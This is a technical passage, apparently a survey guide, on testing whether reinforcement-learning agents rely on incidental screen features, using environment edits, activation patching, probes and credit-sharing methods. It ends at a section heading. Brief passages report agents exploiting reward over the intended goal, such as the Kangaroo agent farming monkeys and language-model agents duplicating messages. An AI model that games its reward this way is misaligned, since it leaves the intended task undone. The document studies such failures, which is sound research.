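Witty and colleagues reached a wider range of states in three ways. They made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game, had it take over a game that a different agent had begun, and started it from positions recorded from four people who played 30 games each. These states differ from the agent's usual games in many ways at once, so the researchers also edited single components of the state in a simulator, which shows more precisely what the agent can't handle.

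Testing on new states is also important. If the examiner came to suspect the lines because they happened to look important in a few frames, the effect in those frames will probably be larger than usual. She can use those frames to design the test, but she should estimate the effect from other frames.

### Frames from the same episode

Two frames from one episode tend to be alike, so 200 frames can contain much less information than 200 independent observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that account for this. Miller wrote them for tests of language models, where several questions may be about the same passage of text, but they apply equally well to frames from the same episode.

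The examiner starts with the difference dᵢ between the aligned and shifted versions of each state. If the states were independent, the standard error of the average would be

SE = √(Var(d) / n)

Using differences within matched states removes much of the variation between easy and hard situations. To allow for clustering, Miller adds the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of observations in the same cluster. If each episode supplies m states and their differences have a correlation of ρ, the result is

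SE_clustered = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the simple standard error is 0.021, and the 95% interval around the effect of 0.35 is 0.31 to 0.39. If the states came from 20 episodes, with 10 states each and a correlation of 0.5 within episodes, the standard error rises to 0.050 and the interval widens to 0.25 to 0.45. The effect is still clear, but an estimate of 0.01 with the same spread would have an interval of −0.09 to 0.11, which is far too wide to show that the effect is below the 0.05 standard. On one reading test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one.

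The best remedy is to use more episodes and take fewer states from each. It also helps to record the agent's action probabilities where possible, because recording only the action it takes adds random variation unrelated to the lines.

### Testing without access to the simulator

Researchers have already built tools for changing some games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes HackAtari, which alters original Atari games by editing the console's memory. Rewritten games, such as those in Toybox, offer more control but may differ from the originals in small ways, so the examiner should check that the agent plays the rewritten game normally before changing anything.

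A tester who can run the agent but not edit the game can edit the pixels instead. Atrey and colleagues note that they could have made all their changes to the Breakout screen this way, though it takes more work. To shift the gridlines, she would erase them, fill the gaps with background and redraw them in their new positions, taking care not to cut through the obstacle. As a check, she can erase the lines and redraw them in their original places. If this changes the agent's choices, her editing has left traces that the agent responds to.

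Editing the pixels of one frame is enough to test a single decision, but testing a whole game requires editing every frame as it arrives. An examiner who has only recordings of past play can look for pairs of frames that are almost identical apart from the lines. These pairs are much weaker evidence, because whatever moved the lines may have changed something else too.

A tester can change a physical scene by hand. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, with each motion more common in front of a particular background colour. In front of the white background, which had usually appeared with the horizontal pull, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time and often pulled horizontally when another book was stacked on top. Repeating the same arrangements in front of the other background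 would give a matched comparison. For agents that read text, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by posing each question with and without a suspected cue.

### Unfamiliar images

A changed screen may affect the agent simply because it looks strange, whichever feature was changed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that altered inputs generally contain values the network never saw in training, so its response may not reflect anything it learned about the feature. The worked test includes an equal change elsewhere to catch this error.

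Witty and colleagues measured how far the activity in the network's last layer was from the activity that training states had produced, and found that their agent did worse as this distance grew. An examiner could choose a control change that moves the activity about as far as shifting the lines does, which would be a fairer comparison than matching the number of pixels changed.

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) recommends keeping altered inputs within the range of the training data, whereas ReCCoVER deliberately picks states that the agent has rarely met. I think both are partly right. A test of a shortcut has to show the agent an unfamiliar combination, because it must break a correlation that held throughout training, but each part of the new screen can still look ordinary. For example, a red light and a moving car are both familiar to the driving agent, even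 if it has never met them together.

### Two changes at once

Moving one object can change its position relative to others. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the Breakout wall, they also changed the tunnel's distance from the ball and paddle, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle moved too. Less obviously, editing the score could corrupt the reward that the examiner is recording, because many Atari agents receive the change in score as their reward. The examiner would need to change only the displayed digits or count the reward separately.

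An edit can also fail without any obvious sign. Amidar's enemies appear to take their positions from a fixed table. Tosch and colleagues explain that if the examiner moves an enemy, it will jump to the next position in the table one step later. A whole-game test would then show no effect, and the examiner might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores where enemies are.

She can easily detect both errors by comparing the full game state before and after the edit, and again several steps later. Only the intended variable should differ at first, and it should keep its new value for as long as the test requires. Subtracting one screen from the other will also show any pixels that changed outside the gridlines.

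### Redundant cues

An agent can rely on two cues when either one is sufficient. Changing one at a time will then have no effect, so the agent will seem to use neither. Beechey and colleagues give a clear example using their road sign, which shows a direction and a distance. One imaginary agent turns right if it can read either "right" or "10 miles", and otherwise chooses at random.

| What the agent can read | Probability of turning right |
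|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 |
| Distance only | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

Hiding either cue alone changes nothing, but hiding both lowers the probability by 0.5. Beechey and colleagues divide this effect between the cues using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among cooperating players. The method adds the cues in every order and averages the change in probability from adding each one. Adding the direction raises the probability by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The distance also gets 0.25. For an agent that uses only the direction, the direction's share is 0.5 and the distance's is 0.

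The result depends on how one fills in a hidden cue. Beechey and colleagues mainly average over the states the agent visits that match the visible cues. This avoids impossible combinations, but it can credit a feature the agent ignores if that feature is correlated with one it uses. In the training mazes where sand always went with a pill on the left, the floor would receive credit even if the agent looked only at the pill. Filling in each feature independently is safer for testing reliance because an ignored feature then receives no credit, although this method produces some impossible screens.

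Testing every combination of features quickly becomes impractical, since ten features have 1,024 combinations. A sensible compromise is to test each suspected feature alone, then together with the features that always accompanied it in training. In Beamrider, the agent might be able to locate an obstacle either by the nearest gridline or by its distance from the edge of the screen. Shifting the gridlines would then have little effect unless the examiner also hid or moved the edge.

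## Tracing a suspected feature inside the network

Shifting the gridlines can show that an agent relies on them, but not where the network represents them or what else could produce the same effect. An examiner with the network's weights can investigate both by finding internal activity that varies with the suspected feature, changing that activity while keeping the screen the same, and checking whether the agent's action changes.

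To find the activity that represents a suspected feature, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier like those Anand and colleagues used to recover game variables. If h is the list of activations in one layer, a linear probe computes the weighted sum d · h, where the weights d define a feature direction. Moving h along d raises the probe's output, but moving it at right angles to d doesn't change the output.

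A researcher can change the network's activity with activation patching. She runs the network on one input, records part of its activity, and inserts the recorded activity in place of the corresponding activity during a run on another input. The network then completes its calculation as usual.

The toy network from the maze, z = 4p + wf, shows why she needs both steps. If the pill is on the left (p = 1), the floor is grass (f = −1) and w is 3, then z is 1 and the agent goes left with probability 0.73. Patching in f = 1 from a run on sand raises z to 7 and the probability to 0.999. If w is 0, the same patch changes nothing, although a probe can still detect the floor type.

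### Naming features and deleting them

An internal search can also begin without a suspect. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, then asked which internal features affected its critic. In this game, the critic estimates the chance of reaching the coin, with a small discount for delay. For the activations a in one hidden layer, they calculated

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

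where F turns the layer's activations into the critic's estimate. The integral averages the gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. Suppose F(a) = min(a, 1) and a = 4. The gradient at 4 is zero, so an ordinary gradient map would give this activation no credit. The average gradient along the path is 0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives the correct effect of 1.

The layer had 32 channels, each a grid of activations from one filter. The researchers reduced them to a few groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table as a sum of recurring patterns. They named each group by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One group responded to buzzsaws, another to coins, and others to moving characters.

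They then examined moments when events differed sharply from the critic's predictions. At one, the critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall in the background as if it were a coin. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network responded to the agent's crouching figure as if it were a buzzsaw. The researchers called these errors hallucinations. Neither lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour, but few examiners would have thought to list the yellow-brown shape in advance as a feature to check.

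To test their labels, they deleted features from the network. If v is a feature's direction, multiplying the activations by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes everything along v and keeps the rest. For v = (1, 0), the activations (3, 2) become (0, 2). They built this multiplication into the next layer's weights and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

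| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature deleted | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature deleted | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly caused the failures that its label predicted. Failures from right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can turn around. But neither label covers all the information the network has about these hazards. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit had produced only about 39% of the possible increase, and the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

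The number of training levels strongly affected how well this approach worked. The researchers trained two agents for each number of levels, and two of them judged whether the features made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | Test levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

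"Understanding RL Vision" proposes that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, training is diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. For example, CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features mostly corresponded to objects. The paper calls this hypothesis "highly unproven". Two researchers rated the features' interpretability subjectively, and for one agent trained on 100 levels, one judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

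If the hypothesis is right, incidental reliance is harder to detect, because the uniform training that encourages shortcuts also makes the features harder to name. The examiner might still notice that something is wrong. For example, an agent trained on 100 levels had features that focused on irrelevant background objects, and its critic's estimate rose smoothly through the level, as if it had memorised how many steps were left.

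Sparse autoencoders, a newer way to find features, re-express a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used them on language-model agents that earned a small reward for each message they sent. Unsurprisingly, one feature captured duplicate messages. While investigating it, the researchers found that the agents had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. They did not test the causal role of most features.

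### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was always near the top right corner. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took one of these agents and removed the cheese. In the maze they show, the agent still moved up with a probability above 80%. To check whether it just preferred going up, they built a maze where it had to choose between a step up and a step left that brought it closer to its goal. It went left with a probability of 96%. Each test used a single maze, so the results illustrate the attraction to the corner but don't measure how general it is.

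*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) had studied the same family of agents on a larger scale. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple model using three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. That is suspicious because only the walking distance should matter to a good solver, although this result is a correlation and not an experiment.

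Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. By eye, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested these channels by patching in their activity from other mazes. The patch changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% serves as a control for how much the patch disrupts the agent for reasons other than the cheese's location. It also shows that the channels carry some other information that affects the agent.

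In another test, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the researchers had found only some of the relevant parts of the network, as with the buzzsaws. The edits also don't establish whether these channels represent where the cheese is or how strongly it attracts the agent, since changing either could change the route.

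Mini and colleagues compared the network's activity in a maze with its activity in a version where the path reached higher in the top right. Adding the difference to the network's activity drew the agent towards the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The experiment showed that the added activity was enough to attract the agent, but not that the agent normally depends on it. They built a similar vector for the cheese by subtracting the activity without cheese from the activity with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, while adding it had no effect. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, reports that the two vectors can be combined, so one edit can make the agent ignore the cheese and favour the corner.

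Another agent may not have a dedicated channel for each object. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* examines an agent trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, because each opened the way to the next. When the locks were gone and the order no longer mattered, the agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. The network used the same channels for all the keys, and the level of activity indicated which key came next. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent collect the green key first 94% of the time.

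Probe accuracy in this network depended heavily on the layer. A probe identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy in the third convolutional layer, but with 20.4% accuracy, about chance, in the last fully connected layer. Failing to find a feature in one layer is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the rest of the network.

### A villager under leaves

VPT, an agent with 250 million parameters, learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video and then from reward. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each of the last 128 frames contributes to the current decision. The agent attended to the latest three or four frames and to certain earlier ones, such as the moment it finished making a tool. This may explain how it can complete a task that takes several minutes with a memory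 of 6.4 seconds.

The attention patterns did not reveal the agent's most worrying behaviour. Jucys and colleagues knew that image networks often recognise objects by incidental features, so they placed villagers under tree leaves. The agent sometimes attacked, but the villagers ran away. The researchers then used invisible barriers to hold a villager in brown clothes still beneath leaves and logs. In about 30% of episodes, the agent killed the villager, which took around 20 punches.

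The researchers concluded that the agent had mistaken the villager for a tree trunk. The agent's other behaviour supports this. It normally starts an episode by walking to the nearest tree and chopping it, and in one recording it punched the villager for about three seconds before looking up and chopping the logs above. A more precise test would keep the villager still and change only the leaves, or only the colour of its clothes.

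Such tests need many repetitions because the agent picks each action at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. In another experiment, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough wood to skip its first task. On the first try, it dropped the wood and went to find a tree. They then needed over 500 episodes to see this happen again.

They used the recorded attack to test the network's internal parts. For each of 300 frames, they set the attention mechanism's 8,192 outputs to zero one at a time and measured the change in the probability of attacking. Removing a single output had a meaningful effect only when the agent was uncertain, and did almost nothing when the probability was near 0% or 100%. The pattern was nearly the same when they measured changes in the logarithm of the probability, so the scale alone doesn't explain it. Presumably several parts of the network supported the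 same decision, and removing one left the others in place.

The researchers also tried letting the agent attack only when it was at least 99% certain. It left the villager alone and still chopped a tree, which suggests that it was less certain about the villager than about a real trunk. But it later got stuck trying to dig through grass, so the restriction prevented the attack but also kept the agent from completing its task.

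In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model web agent that chose from a list of the actions available on each page. In 32.6% of 2,071 cases, it chose something that was not on the list, often a search box that did not exist. A probe applied before the agent began writing its answer scored an invented action higher than a valid one about 80% of the time. Pushing the network's activity along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and disrupted 7% of the valid ones.

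A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect, so the probe's direction was tied partly to the prompt's format. Editing groups of attention heads and other components corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. The input was also redundant. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, and it could recover the right answer from that history when the researchers corrupted the list.

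### Predicting which objects will mislead an agent

An internal feature is most useful if it predicts an error that nobody has seen yet. Bloom and Bailey (2023) made such a prediction in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, using a small network that had learned to imitate successful play in a grid world. The agent starts beside a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and must turn towards the matching object at the end. By then it can no longer see the first object, so it must remember which one it was.

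The network represents each frame as a sum of vectors, one for each item in each square of the agent's view, such as "key at (2, 6)". The view moves and turns with the agent, so the first object can appear in several squares. Bloom and Bailey took the vectors for keys and balls in those squares and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction separated keys from balls regardless of the square. They took this direction to represent the first object and predicted that balls placed in two of the other squares would make the network act as if a key at the start had been a ball.

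As an invented example, suppose a key at the start contributes +1 along this direction, a ball there would contribute −1, and each extra ball contributes −0.9. Two extra balls would bring the total from +1 to −0.8, a change of 1.8, which is 90% of the 2-unit change from actually swapping the key for a ball. One extra ball would bring the total to 0.1, or 45% of that change.

The actual results were close to this for two decoys. On a scale where 0 is the network's original preference and 1 is its preference after a real swap, most results were between 0.80 and 0.90. Results for single decoys were less predictable. In one arrangement, a key scored 0.43 in one square and 0.03 in another.

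Bloom and Bailey then changed the frame's value along the main direction without adding any objects. The network's preference for left or right changed much as it had with the decoys, which is good evidence that the decoys worked through this feature. In one arrangement, however, reversing the feature did not reverse the agent's choice, so the feature doesn't fully explain its decisions. The decoys also misled a second, slightly different network trained on the same data.

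Features were unusually easy to find in this case because the researchers had designed the input as a sum of vectors, which makes linear features easier to find than in a network that processes screen images. They also added each decoy's shape without its colour, so the game would not produce these frames. Still, the experiment shows how a network can use a relevant feature in a way that lets irrelevant objects interfere. The agent needs to identify the first object, but it also counts keys and balls in unrelated squares.

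### Edits outside the normal range

An internal edit can produce activity that no real input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every number comes from a real run. Suppose two numbers describe a network's activity, and the point they form normally lies within 1 of the origin. One run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first number from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and outside the normal range. Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in three common editing methods, including sparse autoencoders.

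The shift is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the direction in which the activity moved. But it can also activate a pathway that normal inputs never use. Suppose the toy maze network calculates

z = 4p + 10 × max(0, f − 2)

Since f is always 1 or −1 during play, the second term is always zero and the floor has no effect. With the pill on the right, the agent goes left with probability 0.02. If an examiner sets f to 3 to get a clear result, the probability rises to 0.998, and she will wrongly conclude that the agent relies on the floor. Grant and colleagues warn that such an edit can produce the behaviour the examiner expected, so a successful prediction does not rule out this error.

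A simple check is to measure how far the edited activity lies from normal activity. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here μ is the average activity and Σ describes how the activations vary together. For a single activation with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3 has a distance of 4. The library flags distances above 2 by default. That threshold is sensible for a single activation but too strict for many together, since normal activity in 100 dimensions typically has a distance of about 10. An examiner should set the threshold from the distances she finds in ordinary play.

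For the agent with the three keys, most of the edits that redirected it by changing one position in one channel needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Setting the activity to zero in every region except one sent the agent to the remaining region every time. This result is more convincing because zero is a normal value.

### When to look inside

Changing the environment should usually come before editing the network's internal activity, because it tests reliance directly. An internal edit skips the step in which the screen image produces that activity. It can therefore show that the agent would respond to a certain pattern of activity without showing that the suspected feature produces that pattern during play.

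Internal edits are more useful when the examiner can't cleanly change the feature in the environment. For example, every maze has a top right corner, so she can't remove it to see what the agent does. Internal edits also help when she wants to know whether several cues affect the agent through the same representation, as the decoys did in MemoryDT.

For Beamrider, she could combine the two approaches. In the invented test, the probability of moving right was 0.95 when the gridlines were aligned and 0.60 when they were shifted. She could record the activity of a few suspected channels with the lines shifted and patch it into runs with the lines aligned. If the probability fell to 0.65, those channels would account for 0.30 of the 0.35 difference, or about 86%. If it fell only to 0.90, they would account for about 14%, and she should look elsewhere in the network. As a control, she could patch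 in activity from other frames with aligned lines, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese.

She would have to repeat much of this work after further training. In the agent with the three keys, the general pattern of activity persisted across saved versions of the network, but the roles of individual channels drifted.

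## Deciding whether a confirmed reliance is incidental, and what to do about it

Suppose an examiner has shifted the gridlines in Beamrider and found that the agent dodges obstacles less reliably. This shows that the agent relies on the lines, but a good player might watch them too. To find out whether the reliance is a fault, she has to study the task rather than the agent.

### The value of a feature to a good player

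Let f be the value of the suspected feature and r everything else the player has observed, including anything remembered from earlier frames. Let Q(r, f, a) be the average return from taking action a and then playing as well as possible. In situation r, the feature is worth

V(r) = E[maxₐ Q(r, f, a)] − maxₐ E[Q(r, f, a)]

where E averages over the values of f that can occur alongside r in the intended task. A player who looks at the feature before choosing earns the first term, and a player who has to choose without looking earns the second. If V is 0 in every situation, the feature is incidental.

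In the T-shaped maze with the pill in plain view, going towards the pill earns 1 on either floor. Both terms are 1, so the floor is worth 0. In the maze where a tile at the start marks the rewarded end, a player who sees the tile earns 1 and a player who doesn't earns 0.5 on average, so the tile is worth 0.5.

The averages depend on which combinations of f and r can occur, and therefore on how the examiner describes the task. Pong shows how much difference this can make.

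### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and each has to move a paddle to where the ball is going. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents were using the opponent's paddle to position their own. Saliency maps had not revealed this because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that was playing sensibly.

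The researchers noticed the problem in an agent they had designed, a SCoBot (successive concept bottleneck agent). A SCoBot works from a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours, and calculates relations such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to play from this information, and a program then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In one Pong state, the tree's output depended on the vertical distance between the paddles and very little on the ball. The researchers then examined the opponent and found that its paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and that the heights of the two have a correlation above 0.99.

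With the opponent invisible but still playing, both the SCoBots and the ordinary agents that play from images fell to about the level of random play.

If the task is to beat the game's built-in opponent, the ball's height adds very little once the player knows the opponent's height, so V is close to 0 and the ball looks almost incidental. Likewise, the opponent's paddle looks incidental once the player knows the ball's height. But a player who could see neither would lose badly, which the examiner can catch by also testing the two features as a pair. If the task is instead to beat opponents in general, including some that don't follow the ball, the ball clearly matters.

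Even then, the paddle has a legitimate use, since a player can aim the ball away from it. The incidental part is using the paddle to find a ball that is already in view. It is therefore better to judge each use of a feature than the object as a whole. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide. When the ball is missing from a frame, the paddle does add information, but an agent that receives four frames at once can usually work out the ball's position from the others.

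In Kangaroo, another Atari game, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys, according to the game's documentation. But an agent can earn more points by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. The monkeys are valuable targets if the task is to score points, but mainly a hazard if it is to rescue the joey. An examiner who defines the task by the reward will find nothing wrong with an agent that never climbs.

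### Timing and distance in the gridlines

Beamrider's lines move towards the player, so they could carry information about distance, speed or timing.

The distance information is probably redundant. In a perspective view, an obstacle's height on the screen already indicates how far away it is, so a player who can measure that height learns nothing more from the nearest line. An agent might still find the line easier to use, but that doesn't make the line relevant by the definition above.

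The lines' speed could matter when an obstacle has just appeared, because one frame shows where the obstacle is but not how fast it is moving. If obstacles approach at the same speed as the lines, a player could use the lines to predict when the new one will arrive. After a few frames, the obstacle's own movement would provide the same information.

Timing is the most important thing to check. If the game releases obstacles, or lets the ship change course, only at certain points in the lines' cycle, a good player could use the lines to time its moves.

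To check, the examiner can collect pairs of states from real play that match in everything except the position of the lines. From each state, she tries every action, continues with the best player available and records the average return. Here are two invented results:

| | Return from left | Return from right |
|---|---|---|
| Result 1: line near obstacle | 8 | 30 |
| Result 1: line far from obstacle | 9 | 30 |
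| Result 2: line near obstacle | 8 | 30 |
| Result 2: line far from obstacle | 25 | 12 |

In result 1, right is best wherever the line is, so the line is worth nothing. In result 2, a player who looks at the line earns (30 + 25) / 2 = 27.5 on average, assuming both positions are equally common. A player who ignores it does best by always going right, which earns (30 + 12) / 2 = 21 on average. The line is therefore worth 6.5, and relying on it is reasonable.

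Repainting the lines is a good way to test whether the agent relies on them, because it breaks the correlations in the game. She shouldn't repaint them to test whether they are relevant to the intended task, because that test has to keep the correlations that belong to the task. If the lines indicate the phase of a hidden clock in the game, for example, repainting them leaves the clock unchanged and breaks the connection she wants to measure.

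The gridline result surprised Woods and colleagues, which suggests they saw no obvious use for the lines. But without a comparison like this one, the lines could still serve as a timing signal.

### Simplified games

Measuring the value of a feature requires a strong player and many repeated games. An easier approach is to change the game in a way that should make no difference to a good player, or even help, and see whether the agent does worse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and others did this on a large scale with HackAtari, the tool that edits the console's memory and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

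In their Pong variation, the opponent's paddle freezes after it returns the ball and moves again only when the agent has hit the ball back. While the ball approaches the agent, the paddle's height no longer indicates where the ball is. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they moved the protective shields one or three pixels to the right, which people often don't notice.

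The table shows average scores for three kinds of agent and for people, leaving out the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of each agent's or person's games. DQN, PPO and IMPALA are learning algorithms, but the IMPALA agents also used a more complex network. A Pong score is points won minus points lost, and random play scores about −21.

| Game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
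| Pong | 19 | 18 | 9 | −15 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | −15 | −15 | 6 | −12 |
| Freeway | 27 | 31 | 33 | 18 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 0 | 8 | 35 | 36 |
| Space Invaders | 4,173 | 1,406 | 11,514 | 238 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 1,314 | 1,533 | 10,415 | – |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 475 | 1,158 | 8,252 | 287 |
| Breakout | 123 | 391 | 303 | 8 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 4 | 4 | 76 | 10 |
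| Breakout, all bricks red | 144 | 413 | 247 | – |

The researchers compared agents with people on 15 games, using one variation of each. IMPALA was the most robust of the image-based agents, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. Human scores rose on 13 games and fell on the other two, a bank-robbery game with extra police cars and Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze.

In the human study, 160 people each played one game, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who stopped playing, didn't finish or had technical problems. (The main text also gives 134, but 128 fits the account of the exclusions.) With only eight or nine people per game, the human averages are imprecise.

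The percentage changes also need some care. The researchers subtract the score of random play before comparing the two versions:

change = [(altered − random) − (original − random)] / |original − random|

For DQN in Pong, this gives (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6, a fall of 86%. People improved by only three points, but this is a rise of 55% because they started barely above random play. DQN played the altered game about as well as people played the original. The study therefore shows that people coped better with the changes, not that they played better overall.

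### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

The researchers chose simplifications to answer an objection to earlier tests, which is that an agent may fail in a harder game only because the game is too difficult. They argue that if people do at least as well in the altered game as in the original, an agent that fails there must have learned the wrong thing.

The human scores are fairly good evidence that most of the altered games are no harder, though practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone played the original game for 25 to 30 minutes before trying the altered one. Freeway players also got an information screen, reproduced in the paper, with a warning that all the cars have stopped, which the agents didn't get.

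But the human scores can't rule out that the agent was just reacting to an unfamiliar picture, because people have seen red balls and parked cars before and the agent has seen only its training game.

Turning every brick in Breakout red had little effect on the DQN and PPO agents, so they don't fail whenever many pixels change. Freezing the paddle in Pong changes only its relation to the ball and leaves its appearance the same. These results, together with the decision tree and the invisible opponent, make Pong a convincing case of a particular shortcut.

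Freeway is less clear because the DQN agent evidently depended on moving traffic, but its score of 0 doesn't show what it used the traffic for. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys and coconuts reduced the PPO agent's score from 13,525 to 0, while the human score rose from 460 to 2,431. The agent may have learned only how to earn points from the monkeys. That would be a serious fault in an agent meant to rescue the joey, but it would not be reliance on an incidental feature.

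The shields in Space Invaders are relevant because a good player needs to know where shots can pass. An agent that had learned to use them properly would adjust when they moved. DQN may instead have memorised good places to stand, or its filters may have responded differently to the new alignment. The PPO agents coped well with a one-pixel shift, but their images had been reduced from 160 pixels wide to 84, so the shift was only about half a pixel in their input. One variant of DQN scored slightly higher after the one-pixel shift but lost about two thirds of its score after a three-pixel shift, so testing only the smaller shift would not have revealed the problem.

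### Sharing credit between cues that agree

When two cues agree, as the ball and the paddle do in Pong, the examiner may want to know how much the agent uses each one. Shapley values give each cue a share of the credit, but the shares depend on how the examiner fills in a hidden cue. The road sign example used by Beechey and colleagues can show how much the shares change.

Suppose half the signs read "right, 10 miles" and the other half read "left, 20 miles". An agent reads only the direction and follows it. We want to explain why it turned right at a "right, 10 miles" sign.

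If we hide the direction and fill it in to match the visible "10 miles", it must be "right", so the agent turns right with probability 1. If we fill it in independently of the distance, "right" and "left" are equally likely, so the agent turns right with probability 0.5.

| Visible cues | Filled in to match | Filled in independently |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
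| Distance only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credit to direction | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit to distance | 0.25 | 0 |

Filling in the missing cue to match the other gives the distance half the credit, even though the agent never reads it. An agent that read only the distance would get the same result. Filling in the cue independently can tell the two agents apart, but only by using signs that don't exist, such as "left, 10 miles".

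Shapley's axioms determine how to share credit once every combination of visible cues has a value, but the examiner has to supply those values, so the axioms don't determine which way of filling in the hidden cues is right. Filling them in independently of the visible cues suits a test of reliance, while filling them in to match the visible cues is closer to a test of relevance, since it measures what each cue reveals about the others. In Pong, matching would give the ball and the paddle nearly equal credit whichever one the agent was following.

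### Ranking the states where reliance matters

An incidental reliance may affect thousands of decisions, most of them unimportant. A state's criticality is how much reward an agent stands to lose by acting badly there. The Beamrider estimates by Woods and colleagues measure criticality, which was 2.95 in the quiet scene and 20 to 29 in the scenes with an obstacle.

Multiplying criticality by the measured reliance gives an upper limit on the expected loss from one decision. In the invented gridline test, the reliance was 0.35 when an obstacle was near, which gives a limit of 7 to 10 per decision. In the quiet scene, the same reliance would give a limit of 0.35 × 2.95, or about 1. The examiner should therefore look first at states where both criticality and reliance are high.

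A safety margin expresses criticality as the number of steps for which an agent could act badly before the expected loss exceeds some tolerance. If the tolerance is 10 and losses add up, the margin in the quiet scene is three steps, because the expected loss is 8.85 after three bad steps and 11.8 after four. In the scenes with an obstacle, a single bad step already exceeds the tolerance. In practice losses don't simply add up, so she should estimate the margin by making the agent act at random from a saved state for one step, two steps and so on.

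These rankings assume that the agent returns to normal play afterwards. If the gridlines stay shifted, its later decisions will suffer too, and several small errors may put it in a dangerous position. An estimate that uses the agent's own reward predictions could also share the agent's faults, as one from the CoinRun critic would. Continuing the game from each of the two actions and counting the reward is slower but avoids this problem.

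### Repairing the agent

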